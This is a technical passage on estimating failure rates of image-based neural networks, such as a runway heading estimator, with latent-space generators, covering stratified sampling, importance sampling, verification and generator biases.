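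Suppose a share s of the tests is invalid, f fails on a share p of the valid tests, and the oracle reports a failure on a share q of the invalid ones. The reported failure rate is:

$$R = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

For 10,000 tests with p = 1% and q = 50%, the counts are as follows.

| Invalid share | Genuine failures | False failures | Reported | Genuine share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
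| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 98 | 100 | 198 | 49% |
| 10% | 90 | 500 | 590 | 15% |
| 42% | 58 | 2,100 | 2,158 | 3% |

Invalid images distort the results more when the network is more accurate. If f failed on 10% of valid images instead of 1%, and 10% of all images were invalid, 64% of the reported failures would still be genuine. In Byun and Rayadurgam's trial, 337 false failures made up a third of the total. If the classifier was counted as failing on half of the invalid images, only 674 of the 300,256 images, or 0.2%, would have been invalid.

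The same formula can be applied to the digit results from CIT4DNN. If the networks disagree on 2.4% of clear digits, the highest rate possible on the real test images, and on half of the unclear ones, then an unclear share of 6% would account for all the faults in the central 99%, and a share of 36% for all those in the far tail. The true shares may be much smaller, but the paper measured realism only in the central 99%, so the rise from 768 faults there to 3,145 in the far tail could be due to weaker network performance, worse images or both.

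Invalid tests can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose 10% of tests are invalid. Network A fails on 1% of valid images and 60% of invalid ones, and network B on 2% and 45%. The reported failure rates are 6.9% for A and 6.3% for B, so B looks better although it fails twice as often on valid images. Invalid tests also affect comparisons between testing tools. On one ImageNet classifier, HyNeA took 94 seconds per test and Mimicry, the StyleGAN-based tool, took 109. In the survey by Weissl and colleagues, 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 29% of Mimicry's. If those shares apply here, each usable image would take about 120 seconds with HyNeA and 380 with Mimicry.

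For the runway, the engineer can correct the fault count by inspecting a random sample. If a person checks 100 of the 1,739 faults and finds that 60 show a valid runway on which f is clearly wrong, the estimate is about 1,040 genuine faults, with a 95% range of roughly 880 to 1,210. The engineer should also check a random sample of the passes. This is the only way to find failures that the oracle missed, and a corrected failure rate has to leave out the invalid images that passed as well as those that failed.

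Removing invalid images also lowers the suite's coverage. If a random 10% of the 13,504 tests are invalid, between about 4% and 10% of the three-way combinations lose all their tests. The engineer should generate new tests for these combinations by drawing other points in the same intervals. If repeated attempts in one combination never produce a valid runway, the engineer should report it as untested and leave it out of the list of regions where f passed.

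## Estimating how often the network fails in each region

A fault count, even after inspection corrects it, describes only the test suite that produced it. To estimate how often f will fail, the engineer has to weight each region's failure rate by how often inputs fall in that region.

### Weighting the regions

Suppose the tester splits the latent space into regions that don't overlap and together cover all of it. If w_i is the probability that a draw from the prior lands in region i, and θ_i is the share of that region's images on which f fails, the overall failure rate is:

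$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

| Region | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Unusual | 0.0999 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Very rare | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| All | 1 | | 0.0029 |

In the very rare region, f fails on one image in five, yet the region contributes less than 1% of all failures. The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 0.074, which is 25 times too high. The rare region can still matter if its failures are the ones that take the aircraft off the runway, so the engineer should report each θ_i next to the total.

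The regions must not overlap, so they can be shells or cells formed from two or three chosen axes, but not the three-way tuples used for measuring coverage. The regions' probabilities come from the prior, and correcting them with real data is a separate step.

### Confidence bounds

The tester draws n_i points from region i, following the prior within the region, and counts s_i failures. The stratified estimate and its variance are:

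$$\hat\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i}{n_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}{n_i}$$

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways to choose tests for models of program code, uses the same estimator and weights each group by its share of a dataset. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester uses the observed failure rates in the variance formula and adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. With 10,000 tests split equally among the three example regions, the standard error is about 0.00055 and the upper bound is about 0.0038.

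This formula breaks down when no test fails, because the estimated variance is then zero and so is the bound. The tester can use the probability of a clean run instead. If f fails on a share p of images, n independent tests all pass with probability (1−p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

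If f passes 3,000 runway images drawn from the prior, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. One failure among them raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A VAE could generate that many images in about two hours at the speed Maryam and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. But an oracle that wrongly reports a failure on even one image in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms.

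When the tests come from several regions and all pass, the bound depends on how the tester divided them. The probability of a clean run is at most e^(−Σn_iθ_i), so the failure rates that remain plausible satisfy Σn_iθ_i ≤ 3. The worst case puts all the failures in the region with the most probability per test, which gives:

$$\theta \le 3\,\max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

Splitting 3,000 tests in proportion to the w_i gives the same 0.1% as random draws. Splitting them equally among the three example regions gives 0.27%, because the ordinary region holds 90% of the probability and gets only a third of the tests.

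### Dividing the test budget

Once some tests fail, the best division is different. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the classical answer, called Neyman allocation. Each region gets tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the results within it, which for pass or fail is:

$$n_i \propto w_i\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}$$

For 10,000 tests on the three example regions, the divisions compare as follows.

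| Division | Ordinary | Unusual | Very rare | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability | 9,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.00054 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.00055 |
| Neyman | 6,698 | 3,293 | 9 | 0.00042 |

The Neyman division is as precise as about 16,000 random draws. The proportional one is barely better than 10,000.

The allocation formula needs the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes using part of the budget for a pilot sample, estimating the spread from it, and allocating the rest accordingly. When failures are rare, the pilot can miss them. A pilot of 500 tests in the ordinary region finds no failure 61% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, and the formula gives no further tests to that region, which holds 90% of the probability. *TS-Neyman* avoids this by drawing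 a plausible spread for each region based on the results so far, so a region with uncertain spread keeps getting tests. A simpler fix is to compute the allocation as if each region had produced one more failure and one more pass than it did.

The gain on real tests is smaller than in the example. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions for language models by the model's estimated uncertainty. The mean squared error, as a percentage of the error with random sampling, was 90.9% with equal division, 91.4% with proportional division and 83.7% with approximate Neyman allocation. The approximation came close to the best possible allocation for those groups, so a larger gain would have required groups that differ more in their failure rates.

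Neyman allocation also gives the very rare region only nine tests, too few to learn much about how often f fails there. The engineer would need about 300 tests there, all passing, to show that f fails on fewer than 1% of the region's images. The engineer could set aside 300 tests for every region and divide the rest by the formula.

### Failure rates from a covering array

CIT4DNN builds its test suites to cover combinations, so the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of θ. The gap between the two is largest when a tester pools suites from different probability bands. On handwritten digits, pooling the tests from the central 99% of the prior, the far tail and the band between them gives a failure rate of 12.3%, although the two outer bands hold only 1% of the probability. Weighting each band's failure rate by its probability gives 5.3%.

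Within the central band the distortion is smaller, because every interval has the same probability. But the algorithm adds rows to reach missing combinations, and nothing keeps the rows in the prior's proportions. If the tester knew the probability with which the procedure picks each test, a standard correction would apply. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* uses for this purpose, divides each result by the probability of drawing it. For a dataset of N items, where y_j is 1 if draw j fails and p_j is that item's probability of selection in each draw, it is:

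$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{y_j}{N p_j}$$

A covering array built row by row has no such probabilities, but the engineer can create them by relabelling the 20 intervals at random, separately on each axis, before drawing the points. Each row is then equally likely to land in any of the 25.6 billion cells, so each test taken alone follows the prior, and the share of failures is correct on average. The relabelled array still covers every combination. For this estimate, the engineer should also leave out the shell check and the solver, since both move points away from the prior. The tests within one array depend on one another, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. The engineer can instead repeat the procedure with ten fresh relabellings and use the spread of the ten failure rates to calculate an interval that accounts for this dependence.

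### Importance sampling in latent space

If failures are very rare, even a good division into regions wastes most tests on images that f handles easily. Importance sampling draws latent points from a different distribution q, called the proposal, that favours failures. Each failure then counts with a weight that undoes the distortion:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ fails on } G(z_j)]\;\frac{p(z_j)}{q(z_j)}, \qquad z_j \sim q$$

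The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every point at which f fails. A latent space with a normal prior suits the method because both densities are easy to compute.

Suppose f fails whenever the first latent coordinate, z₁, exceeds 4, which might correspond to an extreme sideways offset. This happens in about one of every 31,600 draws from the prior, so a tester needs about 3.2 million random images to estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 10%. If the tester draws z₁ from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, half of the images fail, and each failure gets a weight of e^(8−4z₁). About 450 images then give the same precision.

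The best possible proposal is the prior restricted to the failures. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) explains that this proposal can't be used directly, because scaling it correctly requires the failure probability, which is the quantity being estimated. Practical methods approximate the best proposal in steps. For example, the cross-entropy method draws points, keeps those closest to failing, fits a new proposal to them and repeats.

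This search can find one group of failures and miss another. In the example, suppose f also fails when the first coordinate is below −4, which doubles the true failure rate. A proposal centred on 4 produces a value below −4 less than once in 10^15 draws, so the estimate stays at half the true value, and the 450 results contain no sign of the error.

Mixing in draws from the prior reduces this problem. With 100,000 such draws, the tester has a 96% chance of hitting the second group at least once. If none of them fails outside the groups already found, the 3/n rule bounds the total rate of undiscovered failures at 0.003%. Importance sampling therefore greatly reduces the number of draws needed to estimate the rate of known failures, but bounding the rate of unknown ones takes as many random draws as before.

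### What a normalizing flow adds

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested whether searching for the proposal distribution in a latent space improves importance sampling. They trained normalizing flows on the outcomes of three simulators: a small wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 whose automatic system pulls it out of a dive. The flows modelled between 3 and 12 state variables, such as position, yaw and altitude, rather than images.

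Kruse and colleagues used the flow to map a set of failing outcomes into its latent space. They enclosed the points for each type of failure in the smallest ellipsoid that holds them, and counted a sample as a failure if it fell inside any ellipsoid. They then ran the cross-entropy method in the latent space and, for comparison, directly on the state variables. The errors in the table are averages relative to a reference rate from at least a million simulations. The last column gives the typical error of plain random sampling with the same number of samples as the latent search, calculated from the standard formula √((1−P)/(nP)).

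| System | Failure rate P | Latent search | Direct search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.72% | +48%, 4,560 samples | −54%, 11,040 samples | 17% |
| Racing car | 0.62% | −4%, 29,900 samples | −1%, 34,200 samples | 7% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | −61.5%, 300,000 samples | −100%, 895,000 samples | 3% |

The latent search needed fewer samples than the direct search on all three systems, by a factor of 1.1 to 3. It also found a wider range of failures. The coverage score of Naeem and colleagues, applied here to real failures, was 0.79, 0.81 and 0.59 for the latent search, against 0.38, 0.56 and 0.02 for the direct search. The direct search's small average error on the racing car is misleading, because its runs varied by 66 percentage points.

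These gains are over a weak baseline. On the robot and the F-16, plain random sampling with the same number of samples would have been far more accurate. Training the F-16 flow took a million simulations. About 4,300 of those would be failures, and counting them would give the failure rate to within about 1.5%. The method makes more sense when failures are much rarer than 0.4%, or when engineers often change the definition of failure, since they can reuse the same flow for each new definition.

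The F-16 result also shows that a narrow confidence interval does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The estimate was 61.5% too low, yet the 20 runs differed from one another by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A mismatch between the flow and the simulator could cause this, and so could a proposal that covers only some of the failures.

The flow method can miss an entire failure region because the ellipsoids come from failures that someone has already seen or specified. If the F-16 had a third way of failing that appeared in neither the training data nor the engineer's list, no ellipsoid would contain it, and the program would count every such outcome as a success. The engineer doesn't need ellipsoids for the runway network, because running f on the decoded image shows directly whether the network fails.

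### The probability of misclassification per input

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the same weighted sum but take the weights from expected use and make the regions very small. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per input:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Op_i is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. λ_i is the probability that the classifier gets a random input from cell i wrong. The method has five steps:

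1. *Cut the input space into cells.* Measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells slightly smaller than that. Each cell should then have a single right answer.
2. *Estimate the use of each cell.* Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The height at the cell's centre times the cell's volume gives Op_i.
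3. *Find the right answer.* If a cell contains data, their label is the answer. If the labels conflict, set λ_i to 1. If the cell is empty, take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers within it.
4. *Estimate λ_i.* Draw random points in the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
5. *Add up.* Treat all the estimates as independent, so that their uncertainties combine into a variance for λ and an upper bound.

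$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i)$$

Their main example classifies points in a unit square, divided into 62,500 cells. The estimate of λ was 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning that its answers rarely change under small changes to the input. But the method assumes that the data represent actual use, in which case the test error measures the same quantity directly. The voting in step 3 could also explain the gap. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the method counts the cell as error-free. Zhao and colleagues concede that relying on the vote is a strong assumption where a classifier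 has regions of very poor performance.

The upper bound doesn't reflect this problem. The paper reports a 97.5% bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound follows from the paper's formula only if the figure it lists as the variance, 0.000004, is a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound would be 0.88%, which is still half the test error.

Images have too many pixels to divide pixel space into such cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained VAEs with 8 latent axes for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, then estimated the density and drew the cells in the latent space. In each of the most probable cells (170,000 for digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10), they took many samples and measured how often the classifier failed in a small ball of pixel values around each sample. At their reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours for digits and 43 hours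 for CIFAR-10.

The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for digits, compared with a test error of 2.4%, and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5%. Neither estimate comes with a variance or upper bound. Both also depend on treating every small pixel change inside the balls as equally likely. Camera noise, glare and motion blur don't follow that distribution, so the results are better evidence of sensitivity to artificial noise than of failures in real use.

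Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the most probable cells with a random sample. They encode the dataset, decode each latent point to a clean image and place a ball of pixel values around it. They then pick k balls at random and average the failure rates, weighting each by its estimated density w_i:

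$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

This version comes with a variance and a bound, but the weights appear to count common situations twice. If the dataset follows the operational profile, random sampling already picks common images more often, and the density weight then favours them again. Suppose 80% of images show clear sky and 20% show cloud, and both groups fill equal volumes of latent space. Clear sky would then get 94% of the weight. A plain average over the sampled balls would avoid this. The density weights would be right if Dong and colleagues picked balls evenly from the whole latent space.

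They applied the method to two object detectors. The first was for a simulated underwater vehicle, where they compressed colour images of 256 by 256 pixels to 8 latent numbers. The second was for a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Training the second detector on deliberately altered images cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they conclude that such training can make a detector less reliable overall.

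The runway network would need a different rule for step 1, because heading changes continuously, with no gap between right answers. The engineer could count an estimate as wrong when it misses by more than a set tolerance, and make the cells small enough that the true heading varies within each one by much less than the tolerance.

### Proofs over latent regions

A sample can only bound the failure rate in a region, whereas a proof can show that it is zero. Verifiers are programs that compute guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, place the decoder in front of the network under test, so that the two form one network with latent coordinates as its input. The verifier then tries to prove that a property holds at every point of a latent box:

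$$\text{for all } z \in [-c, c]^k:\quad f(G(z)) \text{ satisfies the property}$$

Toledo and colleagues tested 20 properties of a small classifier for clothing images. One property was that whenever the classifier answers "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". Without the decoder, the verifiers proved none of the properties, and the counterexamples they found looked like noise. With the decoder, one verifier proved 25 cases, but these may be only five different properties, because each property was run five times. The decoder had only two latent axes and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, because the verifiers couldn't handle a larger one. For a drone controller with over 475,000 neurons, the researchers dropped the verifiers and only searched for violations.

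A box where the network is proven never to fail enters the weighted sum with a failure rate of zero. In the worst case, the network fails everywhere else, so the bound on θ is the probability outside the box. Toledo and colleagues state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for one axis. With c = 3, the box holds 97.9% of the prior on the runway's eight axes and only about 25% on 512 axes.

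Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, split the network under test into early layers, which extract features from the image, and late layers, which make the decision. A small invertible network maps the features to a latent space. To check a latent set, the verifier runs this small network backwards to get the matching features and then runs only the late layers, so the set does not have to go through a decoder.

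The comparison used a gender classifier on face photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Each of 100 queries tested whether the classifier's answer stays the same along a path in latent space from one image to its variant, such as the same head turned the other way. With a large decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier proved none of the queries and left 58 undecided. With the smallest decoder, it proved 61. The method of Hanspal and Lomuscio proved 88 to 99, taking 0.4 to 2.7 seconds for each. It also proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries for traffic signs and rendered objects with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, two widely used image classifiers.

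Those networks are much larger than the ones Toledo and colleagues verified, but the verifier handled only their last layers, which had at most about 1,500 neurons. The early layers help define the set of features it checks. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that a latent set is not guaranteed to contain all the variations the tester has in mind.

Their proofs also add almost nothing to an estimate of the failure rate. A path between two images has zero probability under the prior. For boxes that vary every axis at once, they could prove fewer than 10% of queries, and only up to a radius of 0.01. If the 32 latent axes followed a standard normal distribution, a box of that radius would hold less than 10^−67 of the probability. The proofs are instead about whether f is stable around particular images.

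Newer work mostly verifies the whole control loop instead of single outputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the usual approach, in which a GAN generates the camera image from a few state variables, such as an aircraft's position and heading, so the GAN and controller together have only those few inputs. The main obstacle is that errors in the computed limits build up. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) traces these errors to the image model at every step, and reduces them by splitting the range of starting states where the two halves make the controller act most differently. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead divides the latent space of a decoder into polytopes, regions with flat sides, and checks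 a driving controller on each.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the most recent result, on an emergency braking benchmark. With a GAN in place of the camera, its procedure reached a definite result for the whole space of starting states, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% of that space undecided. For the colour version, which nobody had verified before, the paper replaced the GAN with a world model, a learned model of what the camera will show, and reached a definite result for over 80% of the space. The world model reproduced held-out camera frames better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

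These proofs apply only to generated inputs, so they don't cover conditions that the generator never draws. For the images it does draw, the engineer can combine proofs with sampling. Suppose a verifier shows that f's heading estimate stays within 3 degrees of the heading given to the generator, over boxes that hold 97% of the prior. If 3,000 tests drawn from the remaining 3% all pass, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.03 × 0.1%, or 0.003%. Reaching that bound by random sampling alone would take 100,000 tests without a failure.

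## How the generator's gaps and biases enter the test classes

Coverage scores, failure rates and proofs over latent regions all refer to images that G can produce, in the proportions G produces them. If G leaves out night images, or produces them a tenth as often as they occur in the training data, the test classes have the same gap or bias. In the runway example, suppose night images make up 10% of the training data, and f fails on 4% of night images and 0.3% of day images, which is 0.67% overall. These figures, and all later ones about night, are invented.

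### Kinds of input that the generator leaves out

A GAN can omit whole kinds of object while its images still look good. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found this by running a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. It compared the pixel counts per class, using the FID formula on the counts instead of on embeddings. On bedroom photographs, the distance from the real images was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

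The team then took real photographs and searched for the closest image that the GAN's later layers could produce. The whole GAN can't produce anything that its later layers can't, so if a good search fails to reproduce an object, the GAN can't generate it. As a control, they ran the search on 100 images generated by the GAN, and it recovered them almost perfectly. When they ran it on real photographs, the reconstructions showed the scenes as if large human figures and fences weren't there, rather than drawing them badly.

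Neither inspecting generated images nor measuring coverage will reveal this fault. Suppose one of the runway generator's eight axes controls lighting, and two of that axis's 20 intervals are night. Of the 448,000 three-way tuples, 16,800 include a night interval. A suite that reaches every daytime combination but contains no night images scores 96.25%. If the generator can't draw night, those tuples don't exist, and the same suite scores 100%.

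*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives two reasons why GANs drop kinds of input. The discriminator may be too small to detect the loss, and GAN training may behave like minimising the reverse KL divergence, which compares the generated distribution p_G with the data distribution p in this order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\left[\log\frac{p_G(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

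The reverse divergence, KL(p_G‖p), averages over generated images only, so it rises little when G omits a kind of image. If G omits a kind with share m and draws everything else in the right proportions, the reverse divergence is −ln(1−m), or 0.105 for a share of 10%. The forward divergence, KL(p‖p_G), is then infinite. VAE training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the training images, which works against a high forward divergence. A VAE trained on some night images is therefore more likely to draw night too rarely, or as a dark blur, than to omit it. But no type of model can be relied on to draw a kind of image that is missing from its training data.

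### Kinds that get too little probability

The forward divergence only slightly penalizes a generator that draws night images too rarely. Cutting their share from 10% to 1% raises the divergence by 0.14, or about 0.0003 for each of the 512 pixels in a runway image. A tiny improvement in how the VAE reproduces daytime pixels would outweigh that increase.

GANs can exaggerate an imbalance in their training data. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained two GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities in *Imperfect ImaGANation*. Annotators judged 50 real images and 150 from each GAN by majority vote. They classed 24% of the real faces as non-white, compared with 1.33% from DCGAN, an older design, and 11.33% from Progressive GAN. The share of mostly feminine faces fell from 20% to 6.67% with DCGAN, but Progressive GAN didn't lose this group.

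The evidence of a drop in non-white faces is strong for DCGAN and weaker for Progressive GAN. Jain and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00105 for Progressive GAN, but a test on their counts gives about 0.014. The 24% comes from only 50 real photographs, so its 95% range is roughly 14% to 37%. Both GANs drew the non-white faces less clearly than the white ones, so a generator may produce rare kinds of images less clearly as well as less often.

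For the runway, cutting night's share from 10% to 1% would confine night to the outer fifth of the last lighting interval. About 675 of the three-way suite's 13,504 tests fall in that interval, and about 135 of those would show night. The suite combines the interval with 400 pairs of position and heading intervals, so at least 265 pairs would have no night test. All 400 would still count as covered because of the day images in the same interval. The estimated failure rate would be 0.34%, about half the true 0.67%.

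The tester can reduce the generator's bias by changing how latent vectors are drawn. *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* proposes a module that remaps the latent noise so that every group appears equally often, without retraining the generator. Remapping can't produce a kind of image that the generator never learned. It also changes the proportions of the images, so the tester then has to reweight the failure rates. If the generator takes lighting as an input, the tester can set the number of night tests directly.

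### Regions that mix kinds or hold impossible images

The narrowed night interval contains both day and night images, much as some of Byun and Rayadurgam's cells contain several digits, so a network that passes on a day image from this interval is also counted as passing on night images.

Other regions contain images that no camera could record, because a continuous decoder also produces images for points between separate groups of data. Suppose the engineer trained one VAE on images of two runways, marked 04 and 22. Points between the two groups could decode to a runway with some other number. Images between day and night might be acceptable, since dusk exists. If the impossible images filled one interval of one axis, only they could cover 1.9% of the three-way tuples. A failure in that interval would be meaningless, and real photographs could never reach full coverage, as with the half-empty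 clothing axis.

Newer generators have this problem in different forms. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) notes that diffusion models often get the overall scene right but distort fingers or invent text in documents, so runway numbers and signs would be a natural place to look for errors. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) reports that tiny changes to the latent vector of a latent diffusion model often cause sudden jumps in the image's content, and that these jumps are more severe when the prompt leads the model to generate something unlike its training data.

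Their way of measuring jumps also works as a check on single regions. The tester moves in K small, equal steps between two latent points in the same cell, decodes each point to an image h_k, and computes:

$$\Delta_k = \lVert h_{k+1} - h_k\rVert, \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_k \Delta_k}{\lVert h_K - h_0\rVert}$$

A high τ means the images take a roundabout path. A step Δ_k much larger than the others suggests a border between two kinds of image, and the tester can look at the images on either side and split the cell there. Liang and colleagues measured the distances between the model's final latent vectors, but a VAE user can measure the distances between images.

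### Equal probability is not equal variety

Two cells with the same probability can hold very different amounts of variety, because G stretches some parts of the latent space more than others. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, derived the effect for generators built from piecewise linear layers. Let J be the matrix that lists how fast each pixel changes along each latent axis. If no two latent points give the same image, the stretch σ and the density of the generated images are:

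$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}, \qquad p_G(G(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{\sigma(z)}$$

The stretch is the volume of images that G makes per unit of latent volume. If the latent space has eight axes, and G doubles all distances in one cell but leaves them unchanged in another, the first cell's stretch is 2^8 = 256 times the second's. A suite with one test per cell still runs only one test in each.

MaGNET corrects for this by drawing many latent points uniformly from a box, computing σ for each, and picking points with probability proportional to σ. To test it, Humayun and colleagues generated up to 10,000 digits with a VAE and counted how many landed near each of 10,000 training digits. With ordinary sampling, some training digits had hundreds of generated neighbours. With MaGNET, none had more than about a dozen. On StyleGAN2 faces, MaGNET reduced the share of women from 67% to 60%.

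MaGNET samples more evenly across the kinds of image that G has learned, but it can't add new kinds. In another experiment, the team trained a VAE on images of the digit 8 that were mostly cyan. MaGNET made the colours nearly uniform, except around red, where the training data had been too sparse for the VAE to learn. On a GAN trained on celebrity faces, it produced more images that weren't celebrity faces. A generator often crosses the gap between two groups of images within a small latent distance, so σ is high there. Sampling by stretch therefore favours images from the gap, which cannot occur.

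The runway engineer can estimate σ by decoding each test point and eight slightly shifted copies, one per axis. For 13,504 tests, this takes about five minutes at the VAE speed Maryam and colleagues measured. Cells with a high σ should get more tests once someone has confirmed that their images are possible. But σ measures pixel changes, so it gives cloud far more weight than worn paint.

Later work on diffusion models supports this caution. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, applied 16 kinds of corruption to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the stretch of Stable Diffusion's decoder for each resulting image. Noise raised the stretch and blur lowered it, so a high value can reflect an image's texture rather than a new situation.

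They also found that stronger guidance, which makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, produced images with less stretch, meaning more typical ones. When they sorted 50,000 images by stretch, variety rose from the lowest groups to the middle ones, then fell in the highest. This fits Salvy and colleagues' finding that their corrected coverage score dropped when they switched guidance on. A tester who defines a class with the prompt "runway at night" and uses strong guidance may get a thousand nearly identical images.

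### Sensor detail that the generator smooths away

A VAE trained to minimise squared pixel error learns to output the average of all the images that share a latent position:

$$G(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

Camera noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging removes it. Every region then contains only clean images, and coverage stays the same. A larger decoder wouldn't help, because eight latent numbers can't record independent noise in 512 pixels. The missing noise matters more at night, when cameras amplify it along with the weak signal.

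The engineer can estimate the missing noise with the Laplacian, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. Liang and colleagues use the variance of the Laplacian to measure fine detail. Independent noise with standard deviation s adds 20s² to this variance. Suppose that on a patch of plain tarmac at night, the variance is 0.010 in real images and 0.002 in generated ones, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The difference of 0.008 corresponds to noise with s = 0.02, which the engineer can add to each decoded image before running f. The real images need to come from the actual camera, since a simulator may not add sensor noise.

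### When the generator and the network share training data

The most serious problem arises when G and f learn from the same images, because both then lack the same cases. Suppose neither has seen a night image, and f therefore fails on 30% of night images. If 10% of taxiing happens at night, f's real failure rate is 3.3%, but tests on images from G would measure only the daytime rate of 0.3%. Running more of these tests would make the engineer more confident in the 0.3% figure without correcting it.

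Filtering can make this worse. In their 2021 study of tools that alter pixels, Dola and colleagues trained the VAE that judges validity on the same dataset as the networks under test. They discarded low-density inputs because the network had too few training samples near them. But a real photograph of the runway at night would also have a low density, so the filter could discard the images on which f is weakest.

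Training the generator on the same data as the network under test is reasonable for checking whether training worked, but not for deciding whether an aircraft can taxi at night. The argument for sharing the data is that Dola and colleagues treat the training examples as defining the valid inputs, so testing a network on anything else may seem unfair.

A generator can also memorise training images and reproduce them (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025, *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*). A region full of near-copies counts as tested, but if f was trained on the same images, passing there is no evidence that it handles new ones. To check for copying, the tester can pool equal numbers of training and held-out images and find the one nearest to each generated image. Without copying, the nearest is a training image about half the time. For 1,000 generated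 images, a training-image share above about 53% would be a warning sign.

In 2025, Humayun and colleagues found a sign of memorisation that can be measured without the training data. They compared 100 prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images with 100 ordinary captions, and the average stretch was clearly lower for the memorised prompts.

### Checking the runway generator for night

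An engineer who has night images can find out what would have happened without them. The check is to leave one known condition out of the generator's training:

1. Set aside all the night images and train a copy of G on the rest, with the same settings.
2. Score the same daytime test suite with both generators.
3. Encode the night images with the copy, and record how many the out-of-distribution filter rejects and where the others land.
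4. Estimate f's failure rate with both generators.

The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Measurement | G trained with night | G trained without night |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a suite that reaches every daytime combination | 96.25% | 100% |
| Night images rejected by the filter, out of 1,000 | 50 | 600 |
| Night images counted in daytime regions | 0 | 400 |
| Estimated failure rate of f | 0.67% | 0.30% |

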